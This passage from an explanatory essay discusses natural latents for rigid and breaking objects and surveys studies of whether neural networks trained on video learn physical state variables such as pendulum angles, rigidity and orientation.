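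The result is different for smaller parts. Two patches of the same blade share all six numbers of that blade's pose, so the theorem applies to each blade as it does to a stone. The opening angle can then be calculated from the two blades' poses. A nanomachine with rigid limbs can be treated the same way if the observer first divides it into limbs.

A weaker condition might cover the state of the whole machine directly. It would require almost any random sample of, say, 2 per cent of the parts to reveal the state, rather than requiring every part to reveal it. This suits a dog, which people can recognize from many different samples of its body but not from a single atom. But a code can spread a message over many parts so that every sample of that size reveals it and no single part contains any of it. The simplest version of the condition fails for such codes. They need parts with an enormous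 number of possible states, so a limit on the size of each part might rule them out, though nobody has proved that it does.

The argument from prediction still applies to the two-limbed machine. If the machine's next movement depends on whether its limbs match, any predictor that forecasts it well must have that fact in its internal state, even though it can't be determined from either limb alone.

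### When the shape changes

The teacup's geometry is a natural latent over time only while it stays the same, and the argument partly fails when the cup breaks. If no pieces are missing and they fit together in only one way, someone who sees them afterwards can still work out the old shape, so redundancy holds for that shape across the break. It fails for the shapes of the pieces, because no snapshot of the unbroken cup reveals them.

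Crushing a stone to powder destroys its old shape. Even a small chance of this produces a large error, because the theorem measures errors in bits. Suppose 2,000 surface points describe the stone's shape, with three coordinates each and 10 bits per coordinate, and nothing else is known about the shape in advance. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone crushes the stone between two snapshots, the second snapshot leaves an average of about 600 of the 60,000 bits undetermined. The error is almost zero in 99 cases out of 100 and total in the other one.

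One reply is to apply the conditions separately before and after the change. Each period then has its own geometry, or several if the object is in pieces. An observer who tracks the patches can tell when to divide the periods, because the distances between patches stop being constant. But this makes the list of variables depend on events, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have settled on the same parts beforehand.

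With slow wear, there is no such moment to divide the record. The steel block loses 50 micrometres from its face in a kilometre of sliding, but its measured geometry stays the same if Alice and Bob measure to the nearest millimetre. If they measure to the nearest 10 micrometres, its measured thickness changes about five times, and snapshots from the start and end of the slide no longer give the same value.

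## What trained models represent when they predict moving objects

The theorem on natural latents applies only to predictors that agree about parts and probabilities, and mathematics alone can't show whether real predictors do. Researchers can, however, examine the internal state of a trained neural network. In most experiments so far, they have been able to recover the variables of mechanics, or something equivalent, from that state. There is less evidence that networks store these variables separately for each object or use them in forecasts. Some networks also have rigidity built in.

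### Counting the variables in a film

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University tried to find out from film alone how many state variables a moving system has. Their program uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the input from that list. It receives two consecutive frames at a time, because a single frame doesn't show velocities. The first autoencoder produces a fairly long list, and the program estimates that list's intrinsic dimension, as Cazzaniga and Giorgino did for proteins. A second autoencoder then compresses the film into that many numbers.

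The test systems included two double pendulums. The rigid one has four state variables: the angles of its two arms and their rates of change. The elastic one can also stretch, and the extra length and its rate of change bring the total to six. Chen's program gave four for the rigid pendulum and six for the elastic one, so relaxing one rigid constraint added two variables, as mechanics requires.

These figures were rounded, however. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the raw estimate for the rigid pendulum was 4.7, which would normally round to five. Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, four, which is reasonable if every coordinate comes with a velocity, but that is already an assumption about mechanics. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) includes a system with an odd intrinsic dimension, fluid flow past a cylinder, which has dimension three.

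In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) reran Chen's method on the same films and compared it with their own method, TIDE, which adds a network that forecasts the next state and a penalty for variables that change abruptly. Each figure from their 2026 version is an average over three splits of the data into training and test films.

| System | Expected | First published count | Rerun of Chen's method | TIDE |
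|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Inflatable figure blown about by a fan | unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fireplace flames | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

In the rerun, the counts for both pendulums round to four, so they no longer distinguish the rigid pendulum from the elastic one. The counts for the inflatable figure and the flames fall to roughly half the published values, and the count for the lava lamp falls from eight to about five. The original run and the rerun of Chen's method may have differed in details such as the length of the first list, which Zhang and colleagues set at 64 numbers. TIDE gives the expected values for both pendulums, but its designers knew those values in advance and chose settings that gave meaningful variables.

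None of these systems is a free rigid body, whose twelve state variables would be much harder to count. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, point out that with realistic amounts of data, estimates of intrinsic dimension often level off at about six or seven. Dividing each variable into ten steps gives 10⁴ combinations for the rigid double pendulum. For a thrown stone it gives 10¹², which is far more than any film could sample.

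### Whether they are the textbook variables

After Chen's program found four variables for the double pendulum, the researchers compared them with angles, velocities, energies and combinations of these. Two of the variables loosely matched the angles of the arms, and the other two matched nothing the researchers tried. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but a different set. Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, took this as a sign that the same physics can be described in more than one way.

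Such differences are consistent with the argument from prediction, which implies that a predictor must encode the information in the state but can use any coordinates to do so. If two restarts both captured the full state, a researcher could train a small network to compute either set of variables from the other. Trying this would test the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis much more directly than comparing each set with the textbook variables.

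Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the variables from Chen's method and TIDE carry similar information but express it in different coordinates. For the rigid double pendulum, Chen's variables share 1.35 units of information with the angles and angular velocities, and TIDE's share 1.39. The difference is within the 0.10 uncertainty of the first figure. But when Zhang and colleagues searched for formulas that give the learned variables in terms of the angles and angular velocities, the average squared error was 0.26 for Chen's method and 0.007 for TIDE. Chen's variables jump abruptly while the pendulum moves smoothly, which makes them hard to express in a simple formula even if they contain the same information.

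The TIDE variables are smooth but still not angles. For a single pendulum at angle θ, the first one is approximately

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

For the double pendulum, the formula for the first variable contains the angles of both arms. The term with the second arm's angle contributes at most 0.09, compared with several tenths for the first arm. The variable therefore mostly depends on the first arm's angle. Even a program that favours simple variables did not fully separate the two arms.

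An autoencoder is also a weak test of what prediction requires. It has to redraw the frames, which show the pose, so the pose must be recoverable from its list whether or not prediction needs it. The list also has to include anything else that changes in the picture. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an autoencoder that attends to the whole film at once and is designed to ignore moving backgrounds and changes of texture.

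### Forecasting without redrawing the frames

Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, remove the need to redraw anything. Their network compresses a short past window X of the film into a list Z_X and a slightly later window Y into a list Z_Y. Training minimizes

I(X; Z_X) + I(Y; Z_Y) − β I(Z_X; Z_Y)

where I is the information that two quantities share. The first two terms penalize keeping details of the film, and the third, weighted by β, rewards lists that predict each other. The ideal result is close to a minimal sufficient statistic for the future.

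Martini and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 films of a single pendulum, with two frames in each window. The best list had two numbers, as expected for an angle and an angular velocity. When they plotted these numbers against each other, the points formed a ring. The direction from the centre gave the pendulum's angle and the distance from the centre gave its angular velocity, apart from an arbitrary rotation and reflection of the plot. A ring suits an angle because it has no jump between +179° and −179°.

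The past and future windows overlapped by one frame, which might have made the task too easy, but windows without overlap gave similar results. The design also favours smooth variables, which is a more serious limitation. The network has to forecast each new list as the old one plus a small change, so the ring's smoothness is partly the designers' choice. It is also unclear whether the films show a real pendulum. Martini and colleagues describe them as experimental, but they appear to come from Chen's collection, and Zhang and colleagues list that collection's single pendulum as a simulation.

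Gulati and colleagues use the same idea to count variables. They give the network a list much longer than it needs and measure how the shared information is spread over it. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the independent connections between the past and future lists, the effective number of variables is

d = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The method gives exactly 4 for four equally strong connections and 3.8 if the fourth is half as strong as the others. On Chen's films, it gives about two variables for the single pendulum and about four for the rigid double pendulum, without rounding to even numbers.

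The number of variables counted still depends on the method. In an artificial test with four true variables, a common way of comparing the two lists, which multiplies them number by number, gave five, while a small network that could combine the lists more freely gave four. Gulati and colleagues also argue that there is no single correct count for a film, because predicting where a body will go takes different variables from recording its shape. This is the difference between state and parameters. A network trained on films of one pendulum does not need to store the length of the arms, since the length never changes.

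*Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) reports an even better match. Its video generator can use up to ten internal coordinates. In all 11 settings, some of which used real recordings, the number needed to account for 95 per cent of the coordinates' variation equalled the expected number of degrees of freedom. But the generator is built on Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes motion in terms of positions and momenta, so it starts with the kind of variables that Chen's program had to find.

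### When the learned variable must be the angle

Additional assumptions can force a network to use the textbook coordinate. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (2026) assumes that the variable in the network obeys the equation of a damped pendulum,

d²q/dt² + δ dq/dt + κ sin q = 0

where q is the angle, δ measures the damping and κ is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. Suppose the network uses a rescaled angle z = cq instead. Substituting it into the equation gives

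d²z/dt² + δ dz/dt + cκ sin(z/c) = 0

which has the required form only if c is 1 or −1. Under the assumptions of the paper's theorem, the learned variable can therefore differ from the true angle only in sign and by whole turns. A weight on an ideal spring would not fix the scale in this way. Its equation has κq in place of κ sin q, so any multiple of q obeys the same equation.

This explains why the size of the swing matters. At 20 degrees, sin q is only 2 per cent smaller than q, so the pendulum behaves almost like the weight on a spring and the film contains little information about the scale. At 90 degrees, sin q is 36 per cent smaller. The experiment uses 30 real films of a half-metre pendulum, ten each from release angles of 20, 45 and 90 degrees. Each network trains on three films, one from each angle, and is tested on the other 27.

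The network finds the angle because the researchers specified the form of the law. Without that assumption, as in Chen's experiment, the angle is one of countless variables that work equally well.

### Pushing one point of a scene

Pendulum films contain one object, so they can't show whether a network divides a scene into several. *Discovering and Using Spelke Segments* (2025) tests this with a video model that predicts how the parts of an image are likely to move. The name refers to Elizabeth Spelke, whose principle of cohesion guided the infant experiments. The researchers give the model a still image and a "virtual push", which specifies that one small patch moves in a certain direction, and the model predicts how the rest of the image moves. Patches predicted to move with the pushed one are treated as parts of the same object. In the published comparison, this method found such objects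 more accurately than Segment Anything, a widely used program for outlining objects in images.

Intervening on the input gives stronger evidence than recovering a variable from the network, because it changes the forecast. If a push on a cup's handle makes the model predict that the rim will move too while the table stays still, the forecast depends on which patches belong together. This shows that the forecasts treat the cup as a unit. But because the researchers change only the input and not a quantity inside the network, it does not show that the network has a separate record for the cup, or a position and orientation stored in that record.

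Moving together is also a weaker property than rigidity. When a flat rigid object shifts slightly within the image, the displacement of a patch at (x, y) is

(a − θy, b + θx)

where a and b describe the shift and θ is a small turn. Three numbers then determine the motion of every patch on the object. A pushed napkin also moves as a group, but its patches do not follow this formula. Fitting the formula to the predicted motion of a cup would show whether the model expects a rigid response, and the leftover error would measure how far the prediction is from one.

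### Accurate orbits without the force law

A network can predict motion well without using the law physicists would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately. But when they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, the forces it gave did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

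The result is consistent with the argument from prediction, which is about a planet's state, not the law. A predictor could store an elliptical orbit's size, shape and tilt, along with the planet's position on it, and work out later positions without computing a force.

Good forecasts of position do, in principle, contain the acceleration. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the positions at three moments separated by a time h, the acceleration at the middle one is approximately

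(r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃) / h²

But this calculation magnifies small errors. For positions of the Earth taken one day apart, the sun's pull makes the sum r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃ only 44,000 kilometres, or 0.03 per cent of the distance to the sun. If each position has an independent error of 0.01 per cent of that distance, the error in the sum is about 37,000 kilometres. Predicted positions that look almost perfect on a plot could therefore give an acceleration that is wrong by about 80 per cent. The network's failure to produce the right force shows that it did not organize its knowledge around Newton's law, but position and velocity might still be recoverable from the network and used in its predictions.

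Video generators sometimes fail to keep a solid object the same shape. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained generators on simulated films of simple shapes that moved and collided according to exact laws. In situations unlike the training films, the generators tended to imitate the most similar training film. They preserved colour most reliably, then size, then velocity, and shape least of all, so a moving shape could turn into a different one that had the same colour in training. These generators could therefore move a coloured patch along a plausible path without keeping the object's shape fixed. Current generators are much more capable, and the result may not apply to them.

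### Rigidity that the designers supply

Networks built to simulate solid objects rarely have this problem, because their designers usually prevent it. Dou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RigidFormer*, describe a transformer that predicts how several rigid objects fall and collide. Its input is a cloud of points for each object at two successive moments. At every step the program does the following:

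1. It summarizes each object's points in a single list of numbers, called a token, and lets the tokens of different objects influence one another.
2. It predicts the accelerations of four anchor points on each object and moves the anchors accordingly.
3. It finds the rotation and shift that bring the object's original anchors closest to the predicted ones.
4. It applies that rotation and shift to every point of the object.

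Four anchors have twelve coordinates, so they can move in twelve independent ways. Six of these are rigid motions. The other six would change the distances between the anchors, and the third step removes them by using the best-fit frame already described for bent bodies. Dou and colleagues prefer anchors to angles because sudden jumps in angles are hard for a network to predict.

The designers therefore impose most of what a natural abstraction would have to explain. Labels in the input specify which points belong to which object, so the program never has to discover objects. Each object also has its own token, so the network represents objects separately by design. The final step keeps the distances between an object's points constant, whatever accelerations the network predicts. The input also includes each object's mass, friction and restitution. The network still has to learn how contacts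 change the motion.

It learns this fairly well. In simulated scenes with objects of 11 shapes, such as gears and teapots, its predictions after 100 frames were off by 0.161 metres in position and 15.3 degrees in orientation. Two earlier simulators that need a mesh, a surface divided into connected faces, had larger errors. HopNet's were 0.176 metres and 17.9 degrees, and those of FIGNet, which models collisions between mesh faces, were 0.516 metres and 25.0 degrees. The FIGNet figures come from Dou and colleagues' reconstruction, and reconstructions can differ noticeably from the original. At 50 frames, the original FIGNet had an orientation error of 14.0 degrees and the reconstruction had one of 7.4 degrees.

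A network trained only on scenes with spheres did almost as well on the 11 shapes, with errors of 0.161 metres and 16.8 degrees. Its training data included no gears or teapots, but it didn't have to learn that they are rigid, because the last two steps move any shape without changing its form.

Dou and colleagues tested a version without what they call differentiable alignment. Its errors after 100 frames were slightly larger, at 0.169 metres and 15.8 degrees. They attribute the difference to the way training corrections pass through the alignment step, so this version apparently still restored each object's shape but learned without those corrections. The test shows that training through the alignment step helps a little, but not how the model would perform if it didn't keep objects rigid.

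Even the untrained program, with random weights, would produce perfectly rigid objects, so the constant distances in its forecasts are no evidence that prediction forces a network towards rigidity. It would be more informative to measure the distances between the four anchors after the second step, before the program corrects them. If training made those distances nearly constant, the network would have learned something about rigidity, although the training targets are the true positions of the same anchors and so reward constant distances.

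Dou and colleagues also apply the program to a humanoid figure with 15 parts and a robot with 31, treating each part as an object. The alignment keeps each part rigid but does not hold the parts together at the joints. After 100 steps, the errors for the humanoid were 0.062 metres and 14.5 degrees, so the network must have learned the effect of the joints at least approximately. Dou and colleagues present this as a preliminary extension.

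### Orientation, built in or learned

A designer can also build in the principle that the laws of motion are the same in every direction. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) compares networks with and without this principle. In the networks that have it, the internal state consists of arrows, and turning the scene turns every arrow by the same rotation. This design lets an observer compute how far the scene has turned by comparing the arrows before and after, as long as they are not all parallel.

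Such a network makes errors of the same size in every orientation. If F is its forecast and E the correct internal state, a rotation A changes the error to

|AF − AE| = |A(F − E)| = |F − E|

because rotating an arrow doesn't change its length. The result holds for any weights, trained or not. Wang accordingly treats the measured equality as a check that the code is correct, and not as evidence about learning.

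Wang trained both kinds of network on three-dimensional point clouds whose orientations covered only a quarter turn about one axis. The ordinary network fitted these orientations, but its error was 17 times as large in the worst of the others (the median of five training runs). On recordings of a real robot arm, the corresponding factor was 11. The ordinary network could therefore forecast accurately within its training range without treating orientation as a variable that follows the same law everywhere.

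Equal errors can still be large. In three dimensions, the network with the built-in principle had an error of about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing will change. Within the training range, the larger ordinary network did at least as well. Wang ran all the experiments on a laptop, so they provide little evidence about large models.

The principle also has to hold in the scene. Gravity makes falling different from moving sideways, so Dou and colleagues rotate their training scenes only about the vertical axis. When Wang made the simulated world depend on direction, the network with the built-in principle made larger errors, but they stayed below those of the ordinary network even when more than half of the symmetry was gone.

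Training examples can provide most of the benefit of the specialized design. When Wang trained the ordinary network on copies of the same scenes rotated in all directions, its error in unfamiliar orientations fell to between 1.06 and 1.46 times its error in familiar ones.
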